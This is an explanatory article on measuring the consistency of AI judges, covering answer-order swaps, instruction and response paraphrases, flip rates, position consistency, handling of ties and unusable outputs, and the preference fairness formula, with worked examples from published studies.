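# Swap and Paraphrase Consistency Metrics for AI Judges

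## What a consistency test asks of an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict or score on text that other models have written. Developers use judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which measure how closely a text resembles a reference answer, work poorly on open-ended questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish the practice. In that study, GPT-4 and 58 human experts compared chatbot answers to 80 two-turn questions. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. According to *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), judges are now also used to score benchmarks, select training data, provide reward signals for training and inform deployment decisions.

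The 85% figure excludes ties and every comparison in which GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers swapped positions. When Zheng and colleagues included ties and counted those unstable verdicts as ties too, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time.

In a consistency test, the tester changes something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers or the wording of the instruction, and checks whether the judge still gives the same verdict. This finds unstable verdicts without human labels.

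### What a judge returns

An item is one thing to be judged, either a question with two answers or a single text to be scored. Judges return three kinds of output.

In a pairwise choice, the prompt contains a question and two answers labelled A and B, and the judge names the better one. Under the standard prompt from Zheng and colleagues, the judge gives a short explanation and then a letter, with C for a tie. Other protocols allow no tie. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls these the three-option and two-option modes and uses both. The difference matters for a consistency test because a judge that cannot tell which answer is better must still pick one in the two-option mode, and the order of the answers may then determine its choice.

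A second format is a label from a small fixed set. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of 880 items for testing judges, asks whether a statement is factually correct and accepts only YES or NO. The third format is a numeric score. Zheng and colleagues use a scale of 1 to 10 for single answers, and *JudgeSense* uses a scale of 1 to 5 for how coherent a summary is. With labels and scores, the judge usually sees one text at a time, so there is no order to reverse, and rewording is the main test available.

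### The swap and the paraphrase

A swap presents the same two answers in the opposite order, so a consistent judge should return a different letter but pick the same winner. Shi and colleagues illustrate a swap with the question of what the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to. One answer is just "5050" and the other writes out the formula. If "5050" comes first and the judge returns B, it has picked the formula. If the judge returns B again after the swap, it has picked "5050" and is inconsistent.

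Zheng and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 judged it more detailed, citing its coverage of dress code and language. When the order was reversed, GPT-4 judged Vicuna-13B's answer more detailed, citing its advice on titles and eye contact. Both explanations read well on their own. The prompt had told GPT-4 not to let the order of the answers influence its decision.

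A paraphrase rewords something while keeping its meaning, so the verdict should stay the same. The term covers two different operations. Bellibatlu and colleagues reword the instruction. One of their pairs is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The statement being judged is byte-for-byte identical in both prompts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), an automated test suite for judges, instead rewords the response being judged while keeping its factual content. A judge could pass either test and fail the other, because the first checks whether the verdict depends on how the tester phrased the request, while the second checks whether it depends on how the answering model phrased its answer.

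### Checking outputs against each other

The logic of consistency tests is older than language models. Testing a program usually requires an oracle, a way of telling whether a given output is right, but often none exists. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that the path returned is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. An engineer can therefore swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the engineer knows the program has a bug without knowing the true distance.

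Chen and colleagues named the method metamorphic testing, and the expected relation between outputs is now called a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication. For a system *f* and two inputs,

$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_{\text{out}}(f(x_1), f(x_2)).$$

If two inputs are related in a specified way, the judge's outputs $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$ must be related in a corresponding way. For an instruction paraphrase, the two prompts call for the same decision on the same item, so the test requires $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$. For a swap, the prompts differ only in the order of the answers, so the test requires $f(x_2) = \sigma(f(x_1))$, where σ exchanges the letters A and B and leaves C, the tie, unchanged. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the general rule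 behind the swap test, which is that exchanging two things in an asymmetrical relation, such as "better than", should reverse the predicted relation.

A violation is stronger evidence of an error when the expected relation is more certain, and for the swap it is very certain. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reversing the order of two summaries cannot change which one is better, so a verdict that changes is wrong in at least one order, whatever the true ranking. The argument holds even for two equally good answers. Both verdicts are then wrong, although partly because the format did not allow a tie.

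The relation for a paraphrase rests on the assumption that the rewording kept the meaning, and it also depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Ludwick and Hsiao point out that a change of formatting may be irrelevant to a judge of faithfulness (whether a summary sticks to its source) but directly relevant to a judge of professionalism. Similarly, if the judge is scoring fluency, the wording is part of what it has to score, so a changed score after a paraphrase may be correct.

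### From letters to winners

The raw letters from a swap test are misleading until each is matched to the answer it stands for. Suppose a test has 200 questions, each with an answer X from one model and an answer Y from another. The original prompt always shows X first, and the swapped prompt always shows Y first. The judge must choose A or B, with no tie. Each question then yields one of four possible choice pairs, where a choice pair is the judge's two verdicts, before and after the change.

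| Letters (original, swapped) | Winner in original order | Winner after the swap | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | X | X | 90 |
| B, A | Y | Y | 60 |
| A, A | X | Y | 35 |
| B, B | Y | X | 15 |

In the third row the first-shown answer wins both times, and in the fourth the second-shown answer does. The same answer wins both times on 150 of the 200 items, so the judge agrees with itself three quarters of the time. Comparing the letters directly would wrongly put that rate at one quarter, because it would count the 50 items where the letter stays the same, and a perfectly consistent judge would change its letter whenever the answers are swapped.

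Sorting the items by winner gives the agreement table, which later sections use for every calculation on this example.

| | X wins after the swap | Y wins after the swap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X wins in original order** | 90 | 35 | 125 |
| **Y wins in original order** | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| **Total** | 105 | 95 | 200 |

The diagonal holds the 150 stable items, and the other two cells hold the 50 that changed. The totals in the margins show only the net effect of those changes. X wins 125 comparisons when it comes first and 105 when it comes second. The drop of 20 is the difference between the 35 items X won only when it came first and the 15 it won only when it came second. If the changed items had split 25 and 25, X would have won the same number in both orders, and a tester looking only at win rates would not have noticed that a quarter of the verdicts depended on position.

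The off-diagonal cells mean "first wins" and "second wins" only because X came first in every original prompt. If the tester had shuffled the original order between items, each of those cells would mix the two kinds of change, and the tester would need the letters as well as the winners to separate them.

A tie option raises the number of possible choice pairs from four to nine. Shi and colleagues count a tie in both orders (C followed by C) as consistent. They treat a tie in only one order as a change and assign it a direction. For example, A followed by C means that X won when shown first but tied when shown second, so that pair favours the first position. Zarei and colleagues separate these half-changes from full reversals, since moving from a preference to a tie is a milder disagreement than choosing the opposite winner.

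The table for an instruction paraphrase has the same layout, with one wording along the rows and the other along the columns. The answers stay in the same order, so the letters need no translation. The table also has two rows and two columns for a YES/NO judge, and five of each for a judge that scores from 1 to 5.

### A stable verdict can still be wrong

The agreement table sets only wide limits on the judge's accuracy. Suppose that one answer really is better on every item. The judge was then right once and wrong once on each of the 50 changed items, and either right twice or wrong twice on each of the 150 stable items. So between 50 and 350 of its 400 verdicts are right, an accuracy of 12.5% to 87.5%. This range widens as fewer verdicts change, and a judge with no changed verdicts could have any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

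A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes the swap test and the instruction-paraphrase test on every item, because length does not depend on position or on the wording of the instruction, yet it may be wrong every time. Real judges favor longer answers to varying degrees. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries, and the longer one won 74% of the decided pairs when length was uncontrolled and 57% when every summary was held to a length budget. Longer summaries may sometimes be better, so the 74% does not by itself measure error. Zheng and colleagues found clearer evidence of bias when they padded 23 answers containing lists by adding a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time.

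Comparing a judge with human votes does not always expose the length rule either. In the preference votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues drew on, people chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons, so a judge that only compared lengths would have agreed with them about that often. The researchers rebalanced their benchmark until such shortcuts did no better than chance.

A cruder judge can pass some tests and fail others. One that always answers A never changes its verdict when the instruction is reworded, but it fails the swap test on every item. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw something similar in an earlier version of their benchmark, which placed the correct answer first in every pairwise item. Most judges gave the same verdict under both wordings on 100% of those items, a score that reflected the layout of the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a related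 result in working judges, which showed very high agreement when given the same items again but also had severe position bias. A judge that gave every summary a 4 out of 5 would be perfectly stable under any test where the score should stay the same. On the coherence task in JudgeSense, it would also match the human label 34.8% of the time, not very far behind the 45.2% of the best of 25 real judges.

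A test in which the verdict should change exposes the constant judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* includes one, which inverts the content of a response so that its label should flip. Ludwick and Hsiao went further and generated tests specific to each scoring criterion, many of which predict the direction a score should move. They then ranked 11 judge models by how often each passed, and compared the ranking with the models' accuracy against human labels on faithfulness. The rank correlation was 0.852 for their own tests and 0.100 for the fixed tests of *Judge Reliability Harness* (1 would mean identical rankings). The evidence is limited to 11 models and one criterion, and the second figure rests on only 55 test cases, but it does count against using a pass rate on generic tests as a stand-in for accuracy.

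### Five questions about a changed verdict

A consistency test can measure several things, and a metric that captures one may be useless for another. Flip rates and consistency rates measure how often verdicts change, which in the example is 50 times in 200. Preference fairness measures the direction of those changes with a signed score. In the example, the changes split 35 to 15 in favour of whichever answer came first.

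Some of those 50 verdicts might have changed even if the tester had sent the identical prompt twice, since many judges do not return the same output every time. The tester therefore also needs a baseline count of the verdicts that change when the prompt is repeated exactly. Repeats cannot replace the consistency test, because, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes, agreement across repeated samples at one prompt measures only sampling noise, and detecting an effect of phrasing requires varying the phrasing. A judge that answers YES to nearly everything will also agree with itself on most items whatever the tester changes, and chance-corrected agreement is meant to discount this.

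Finally, a consistency test should measure how far the verdict moved. A choice between two answers can only switch from one to the other, but a score can change from 4 to 5 or from 5 to 1, and a count of changes doesn't distinguish between these. Numeric scores therefore need measures of correlation, agreement and average shift.

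## Counting changed verdicts: flip rates and consistency rates

The simplest summary of a consistency test is the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes. Let $w_i$ be the winner that the judge picks on item $i$ with the original prompt, and $w_i'$ the winner it picks after the change. For a test of $n$ items,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[w_i \neq w_i'],$$

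where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The consistency rate is one minus the flip rate, and for a swap its usual name is position consistency (PC). In the example with 200 questions, 50 winners changed, so the flip rate is 50/200 = 0.25 and PC is 0.75.

For a judge that returns labels, these rates compare labels instead of winners. Bellibatlu and colleagues call the consistency rate across two wordings of an instruction the Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS). Despite the name, a higher score means a more stable judge.

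### The figures from 2023

Zheng and colleagues reported a consistency rate for swaps in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 first-turn questions twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. This was a hard test because two answers from the same model are sometimes so alike that people cannot tell which is better. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of other models, it was consistent on 67.5% of the pairs with Claude-v1, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B and 98.8% with LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model.

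Peiyi Wang and colleagues measured the opposite quantity, which they called the conflict rate, in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023). With ChatGPT as the judge, the winner changed in 82.5% of comparisons between Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, and in 52.5% of comparisons between Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B. GPT-4 had lower rates on both, and was more likely to change its verdict when the two answers' scores were close.

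Shi and colleagues likewise report that PC rises with the difference in quality between the answers, but part of their result follows from how they measure that difference. They calculate how often a model beats a fixed opponent, counting each inconsistent pair as half a win, and take the distance of this win rate from one half. If the model wins a share $w$ of the pairs in both orders and loses a share $l$ in both orders, this distance is $|w - l|/2$. Since $w + l$ cannot exceed PC, the measured quality gap for a judge with a PC of 0.4 cannot exceed 0.2, however different the answers are. The comparisons by Zheng and colleagues do not have this problem, and they also suggest that consistency rises with the quality gap. A flip rate depends on the items as well as the judge, and a tester can make it almost as high or low as desired by choosing answers that are closer or further apart in quality.

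### More than two answers

Shi and colleagues give a general formula for PC that covers any number of answers:

$$PC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[(C^j_1, \dots, C^j_p) \in V\right].$$

Here $p$ is the number of answers in each list, $C^j_k$ is the letter that the judge returns for item $j$ in the $k$-th order, and $V$ is the set of letter sequences that point to the same winner in every order. For two answers, $V$ contains (A, B) and (B, A), plus (C, C) if the judge may declare a tie.

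Three answers have six possible orders. Shi and colleagues use three of them, so that each answer appears exactly once in each position. For answers X, Y and Z, a consistent judge would return one of these columns of letters:

| Order shown | X always wins | Y always wins | Z always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | A | B | C |
| Y, Z, X | C | A | B |
| Z, X, Y | B | C | A |

Rotating a list of four answers takes four calls rather than the 24 needed to test every order, though it leaves the test incomplete. In the table, Y comes directly after X in two of the orders, but X never comes directly after Y. A judge might therefore pass even if its assessment of an answer depends on the one just before it.

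PC usually falls as the list grows. In the tests by Shi and colleagues on answers to MT-Bench (the questions from Zheng and colleagues), GPT-4o went from 0.76 with two answers to 0.68 with three, Claude-3.5-Sonnet from 0.82 to 0.67, and GPT-3.5-Turbo from 0.70 to 0.34. Some of this drop occurs because a judge is less likely to be consistent by chance when there are more answers. A judge that picked a position at random, with no tie option, would choose the same answer in both orders of a pair half the time. With three answers, it would choose the same one in all three orders in only 3 of the 27 possible letter sequences, or one time in nine. For $p$ answers the probability is $p^{1-p}$, which is less than 2% for four. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 0.34 with three answers is therefore not directly comparable to its 0.70 with two.

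Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, ran a similar test on six judges and 439 questions. With two answers, the share of unchanged verdicts ranged from 0.566 for ChatGPT to 0.832 for Claude-3.5. When they rotated lists of three and four answers, most judges fell below 0.5. They call the share of verdicts that stay the same after a change the "robustness rate", and they use "consistency rate" only for agreement when the judge sees the identical prompt twice. Mistaking their consistency rate for PC would raise ChatGPT's score on these questions from 0.566 to 0.906.

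### Ties

The table below lists the nine pairs of choices a judge with a tie option can make, with X again first in the original prompt. The last two columns show how each pair is classified by Shi and colleagues and in *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| Letters (original, swapped) | Verdicts | Shi and colleagues | Ai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | X, then X | consistent | no error |
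| B, A | Y, then Y | consistent | no error |
| C, C | tie, then tie | consistent | no error |
| A, A | X, then Y | favours first | swap error |
| A, C | X, then tie | favours first | swap error |
| C, A | tie, then Y | favours first | swap error |
| B, B | Y, then X | favours later | swap error |
| B, C | Y, then tie | favours later | swap error |
| C, B | tie, then X | favours later | swap error |

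*LLMAdBench* is a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers. Its judges compare two copies of an answer with the same advertisement in different places and answer six questions about each pair, such as which copy reads more naturally. Swap error is the share of choice pairs that fall in the six error rows of the table, which equals one minus PC as Shi and colleagues define it. Across eight judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, swap error averaged 31.40%, and the most stable judge had 24.36%. The average was 28.93% when the answer labelled the advertisement as sponsored and 33.87% when it did not.

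Swap error counts full reversals and also verdicts that moved only between a preference and a tie, so Ai and colleagues overstate the result when they write that even the most stable models "reverse roughly one quarter of their decisions". Moves to or from a tie may be common here, since the prompt told the judges to choose a tie whenever they were uncertain or the difference was minor.

The rule for ties can change a flip rate by a factor of three. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of answers in both orders. It picks the same winner twice on 120 pairs and declares a tie twice on 20. On another 20 it reverses its choice completely, and on the remaining 40 it picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other. Four reasonable rules give four flip rates:

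| Rule | Calculation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count any change | (20 + 40) / 200 | 0.30 |
| Count only full reversals | 20 / 200 | 0.10 |
| Drop every item with a tie in either order | 20 / 140 | 0.143 |
| Count a move between a win and a tie as half | (20 + 40 × ½) / 200 | 0.20 |

Zarei and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by naming the components separately. In this example, their strict reversal rate is 0.10 and their total order disagreement is 0.30. They also divide the consistent verdicts into winner coverage (the same winner twice, 0.60) and stable abstention (a tie twice, 0.10). A reader can rebuild every row of the table from the strict reversal rate, winner coverage and stable abstention. The half-changes are the remaining 0.20, and dropping the tied items gives 0.10 / (0.60 + 0.10) = 0.143.

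If the judge has no tie option, all four rules give the same result. Zarei and colleagues ran such a forced-choice test on 1,200 pairs of summaries, and the flip rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

The best rule depends on how developers use the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. Under that procedure, a half-change and a full reversal both produce a tie, so the flip rate should count either as a flip. Other developers might average the verdicts from the two orders, scoring a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. Counting each half-change as half a flip then gives a flip rate equal to the average distance an answer's score moves between orders.

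A narrower measure counts only full reversals, where the judge names opposite winners in the two orders. A judge can score better on it by declaring more ties, even if those ties appear in one order and not the other. Dropping tied items is harder to defend, because a judge could declare a tie on 190 of 200 items, keep its choice on the other ten, and get a flip rate of zero based on 5% of the test. The remaining items also differ from judge to judge, so the judges' flip rates cover different items.

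The paper by Shi and colleagues, though careful, is inconsistent about when judges could declare a tie. According to the main text, they had no tie option on MT-Bench but had one on DevBench, a benchmark of software-development tasks; according to the appendix on agreement between judges, it was the reverse. This makes GPT-4's PC of 0.82 on MT-Bench and 0.83 on DevBench hard to compare, because a judge choosing at random would score one half without a tie option and one third with one.

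### Unusable outputs

Judges sometimes refuse to answer, return a verdict in the wrong format, or receive a prompt too long for them to process. The tester then has to decide how to count the item. Suppose that out of 200 items, 135 have stable verdicts, 45 have changed verdicts, and 20 lack a usable verdict in at least one order.

| Treatment of the 20 items | Flip rate | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|
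| Drop them | 45 / 180 = 0.25 | 135 / 180 = 0.75 |
| Keep them as a separate category | 45 / 200 = 0.225 | 135 / 200 = 0.675 |
| Count them as changes | 65 / 200 = 0.325 | 135 / 200 = 0.675 |

Zheng and colleagues count errors as a separate category. They report that GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46.2% of pairs, changed its verdict on 51.2% and produced errors on 2.5%, so one minus the consistency rate overstates the share of changed verdicts. Shi and colleagues divide by the number of valid evaluations, which excludes errors. The choice makes little difference when errors are rare. Excluding the two unusable pairs from the 2023 test would raise GPT-3.5's consistency only from 46.2% to 47.4%.

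A high error rate can make the figure meaningless. Gemini-1.5-flash has a PC of 0.92 on DevBench, the highest of the 15 judges that Shi and colleagues compare, but also an error rate of 96%. If that rate applies to pairs, the 0.92 was calculated from about 45 of 1,120 pairs. The judge's consistency over the whole benchmark could be anything from 4%, if every missing pair would have been inconsistent, to almost 100%. Shi and colleagues flag the result as invalid for lack of data and leave this judge out of their later analysis of DevBench.

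The same row of their results shows how much the denominator matters. Gemini-1.5-flash scores only 0.04 on their measure of agreement across identical prompts, which matches the 4% of its outputs that were usable. Gemini-1.5-pro's score of 0.87 also matches its share of usable outputs, since its error rate is 13%. Errors appear to lower the score in this column but to be excluded from the next.

Dropping unusable outputs can bias the flip rate, because they probably do not occur at random. Refusals tend to occur on sensitive questions, and prompts that exceed a length limit contain long answers. Arguably, an item should also count as changed if the judge gives a verdict in one order and refuses in the other, because the order made a difference. A fair report can give the range of possible flip rates. With $k$ changed items and $m$ unusable ones out of $n$, the flip rate lies between $k/n$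 and $(k+m)/n$, which in the example above is 0.225 to 0.325.

The problem grows with the number of calls each item requires. If each call fails independently 5% of the time, a swap test loses about 10% of its items and a test with six versions loses about 26%. Grouping questions into one call has a similar effect. Ai and colleagues accept a judge's response only if it contains valid choices for all six questions, so one malformed choice removes all six verdicts.

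### Several versions of each item

A tester can also present an item in more than two versions, for example with five wordings of the instruction. The verdicts on one item then need a summary of their own before the tester can average over items. Suppose that $m$ versions of an item produce each verdict $k$ a total of $n_k$ times. Three summaries are common:

- Average pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of versions that have the same verdict, $\sum_k n_k(n_k-1) / [m(m-1)]$.
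- Majority share is the share of versions that give the most frequent verdict, $\max_k n_k / m$.
- Unanimity is 1 if every version gives the same verdict and 0 otherwise.

If a judge picks X under four wordings and Y under a fifth, six of the ten pairs of wordings give the same verdict. Average pairwise agreement is therefore 0.6, majority share is 0.8 and unanimity is 0.

The differences remain after averaging over many items. Suppose a judge has two possible verdicts and a usual verdict on each item, and departs from the usual verdict independently on each version 5% of the time. Two versions get the same verdict if the judge gives its usual verdict on both or departs from it on both, which has probability $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$. All $m$ versions get the same verdict with probability $0.95^m + 0.05^m$.

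| Versions per item | Average pairwise agreement | Majority share | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.953 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.905 | 0.950 | 0.774 |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.950 | 0.599 |

The judge is equally stable in every row. Unanimity falls because each extra version adds another chance of a differing verdict, so unanimity rates are comparable only between tests with the same number of versions. Majority share makes the judge look more consistent than it is, because with two possible verdicts the share can never fall below one half. Even a three-to-two split scores 0.6.

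Real departures are unlikely to be spread so evenly, since judges' verdicts change more often on close comparisons. Suppose instead that 80% of items never produce a departure, while on the other 20% each version departs a quarter of the time. The average rate of departure is still 5%. Average pairwise agreement rises slightly, to 0.925, but unanimity is now 0.848 with five versions and 0.811 with ten. Reporting both summaries helps distinguish a judge that lapses occasionally on all items from one that is unreliable on a small group of them.

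Some testers compare each new version only with the original prompt. This simplifies the analysis but gives the original special weight. If the original wording favours X and five new wordings all favour Y, agreement with the original is zero, while average pairwise agreement is 0.67 and majority share is 0.83. Only one wording produces a different verdict from the rest, but the zero alone would make the judge look erratic.

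### Every pair among six answers

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the swap test from single pairs to whole sets of answers. Their test suite, Sage, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, so each question takes 30 calls. When answer $i$ is shown before answer $j$, the verdict $y_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ wins, −1 if it loses and 0 if they tie. A consistent judge should satisfy $y_{ij} = -y_{ji}$.

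Intra-Pair Instability (IPI) measures local consistency as the share of the 15 pairs that break this rule, averaged over the questions. It is a flip rate that counts any change in verdict, including a tie in one order and a win in the other. In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs, the share was 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

A judge can prefer the same answer in both orders for every pair and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its IPI would be zero, but no ranking fits those preferences. Feng and colleagues therefore add a second measure, Weak Total Order Violation (TOV), which is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The circular preference above has a TOV of 2, because one comparison has to change in both orders.

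The two measures overlap. Any ranking requires opposite verdicts in the two orders of a pair, so each unstable pair needs at least one correction, and

$$TOV \geq 15 \times IPI.$$

Feng and colleagues also tested human judges, who had an IPI of 0.332 and a TOV of 6.523 on complex tasks. With 15 pairs per question, instability under a swap accounts for at least 5 of those 6.5 corrections. TOV therefore mostly counts the same flips again, and its excess over $15 \times IPI$ is a more useful sign of circular preferences than TOV itself.

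Sage also gives better evidence that close comparisons cause flips, because Feng and colleagues determined the difficulty before any judge saw the answers. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers to each question in the easy set, while Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six in the hard set. Inconsistency was roughly 200% higher on the hard set. Even the best judges of late 2025, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the hard cases.

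IPI also correlated with accuracy. Across 13 models, its rank correlation was 0.802 with results on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark with human labels, and 0.890 with results on RewardBench2. These are far higher than the 0.100 that Ludwick and Hsiao found for generic tests of a faithfulness judge. One possible reason is that the 13 models vary widely in general ability, and greater ability would improve both consistency and accuracy. If so, IPI would help someone choose between a weak model and a strong one, but be less useful for comparing two strong judges.

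### Two orders crossed with three rubrics

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) vary both order and instruction. Five judges see each item under six conditions (two orders and three rubrics), which gives 30 judgments per item. The standard rubric asks for the better or correct response. The strict rubric adds that a response with any material error should lose, and the evidence-first rubric asks the judge to check factual support before choosing. The rubrics therefore differ in criterion as well as wording. In one example, the task is to write an eight-character password, and one of the two responses has ten characters. A judge that switched to the shorter password under the strict rubric would be following its instructions.

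Six conditions form 15 pairs, of which three differ only in order, six only in rubric, and six in both. Averaging over all 15 would hide how much of the instability came from the swap. Ba and colleagues instead compare each of the five changed conditions with the one that uses the original order and standard rubric.

They also measure how much the judge's probabilities change. They use the probabilities that the judge assigns to the letters A and B to calculate a given answer's probability of winning, then do the same after the swap, when that answer has the other letter. This captures shifts that a flip rate misses, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.55, which leaves the winner unchanged. A flip rate does count a fall from 0.51 to 0.49, even though the probability moves by only 0.02.

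Ba and colleagues do not average these observed shifts directly. They first fit a statistical model to the log-odds of the probabilities:

$$\text{logit}(p_{ijc}) = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \epsilon_{ijc}.$$

The term $q_i$ is the panel's shared preference on item $i$, $a_j$ is how strongly judge $j$ responds to it, and $b_j$ is the judge's general leaning towards the answer that came first in the original prompt. The effect of condition $c$ has a part common to all judges, $\delta_c$, and a part specific to each judge, $\kappa_{jc}$. The last term is random error. For each item, Ba and colleagues calculate the average absolute change in the predicted probability, once for the common effect and once for the judge-specific effect.

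Unlike a plain count of flips, this summary is limited by its assumption that each condition shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every item. An item's predicted sensitivity therefore depends only on how evenly matched the panel judges the two answers to be. An effect of 0.5 on the log-odds scale moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.97. If the strict rubric strongly affects one lopsided item and has no effect on another, the model has no separate term for the difference.

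The measure is meant to find verdicts that need human review. In one comparison from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, every judge on the panel chose the same answer in the original condition, but the human vote favored the other. The item's predicted sensitivity was at the top of the range, which would have flagged it despite the unanimous panel. Ba and colleagues combine sensitivity with two measures of uncertainty into a single risk score. Over five benchmarks, a wrong panel verdict received a higher risk score than a right one 70.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best simpler method. That gain does not show how much sensitivity contributes, because two of the benchmarks had only the original condition and so provided no sensitivity measure.

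## Which way the verdict moves: preference fairness and position bias

A flip rate measures how often a swap changes the verdict, but not which position benefits. In the example with 200 questions, the 50 changed verdicts split 35 to 15 in favour of whichever answer came first. Another judge might also change 50 verdicts but split them 25 and 25. Both judges have a PC of 0.75, but only the one with the 35 to 15 split favours the first position overall.

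Balanced flips mostly average out over many comparisons, but flips in one direction do not. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in judges used to select training data. Each judge compared every pair of candidate answers to a question once, with the earlier-listed candidate always shown as Response A. Listing order had almost no relation to quality, so with four candidates, each list position should have won about 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which favours the second response in a pair, selected the last-listed answer 44.6% of the time. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, which favours the first, selected the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time.

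### Two older measures and a new formula

A primacy flip is a changed verdict that favours whichever answer comes first, and a recency flip is one that favours whichever comes later. Let $p$ be the number of primacy flips and $r$ the number of recency flips in a test of $n$ items. In the example, $p = 35$, $r = 15$ and $n = 200$.

Shi and colleagues describe two ways earlier researchers measured direction. The first divides each count by the number of items, which gives a primacy rate of 35/200 = 0.175 and a recency rate of 15/200 = 0.075. They object that this measure depends on the size of the dataset, which makes results hard to compare across datasets.

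The second measure uses only the inconsistent items. Of the 50 changed verdicts, 70% are primacy flips and 30% are recency flips. Shi and colleagues call these shares the inconsistent primacy rate (ipr) and the inconsistent recency rate (irr). They object that these rates penalise a generally reliable judge too heavily for a few inconsistent verdicts. A judge that changes 3 verdicts out of 1,000, all towards the first answer, has an ipr of 1, the same as a judge that always picks the first answer.

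Their own measure, preference fairness (PF), multiplies the two together:

$$PF_{\text{raw}} = (r \times irr) - (p \times ipr).$$

They then rescale the result so that it runs from −1 to 1:

$$PF = \frac{PF_{\text{raw}} - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}} \times 2 - 1,$$

where $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest raw scores that a judge could get. A PF of −1 means that every item is a primacy flip, 1 means that every item is a recency flip, and 0 means that the judge favours neither position.

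### What the formula reduces to

The product looks like a weighting scheme, but the weights cancel. Since $irr = r/(r+p)$ and $ipr = p/(r+p)$,

$$PF_{\text{raw}} = r \cdot \frac{r}{r+p} - p \cdot \frac{p}{r+p} = \frac{r^2 - p^2}{r+p} = r - p.$$

The highest possible raw score is $n$, when all the items are recency flips, and the lowest is $-n$. Putting these into the second formula gives

$$PF = \frac{(r - p) + n}{2n} \times 2 - 1 = \frac{r - p}{n}.$$

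PF is therefore the recency rate minus the primacy rate. When there are no flips, PF is 0, although the raw formula would divide by zero. In the example, the raw formula gives 15 × 0.3 − 35 × 0.7 = −20, and subtracting the counts directly gives 15 − 35 = −20. PF is therefore −20/200 = −0.10, a mild lean towards the first answer.

*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) reuses the formula but describes ipr and irr differently, as the shares of prompts in which the better answer comes first and second, respectively. Both shares are one half when a test shows every pair in both orders, so the raw score, using counts, becomes $(r - p)/2$, and its extremes become $\pm n/2$. Rescaling cancels the factor of one half, so PF is again $(r-p)/n$.

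PF is the first of the older measures with one rate subtracted from the other, so the claim that it improves on that measure is weak. The objection about dataset size is valid for raw counts, since doubling the dataset would roughly double $p$ and $r$, but the rates $p/n$ and $r/n$ would stay about the same. Rates from a small dataset are noisier, and so is PF. The subtraction also loses information, because a judge with no flips and a judge with 40% primacy flips and 40% recency flips both have a PF of 0.

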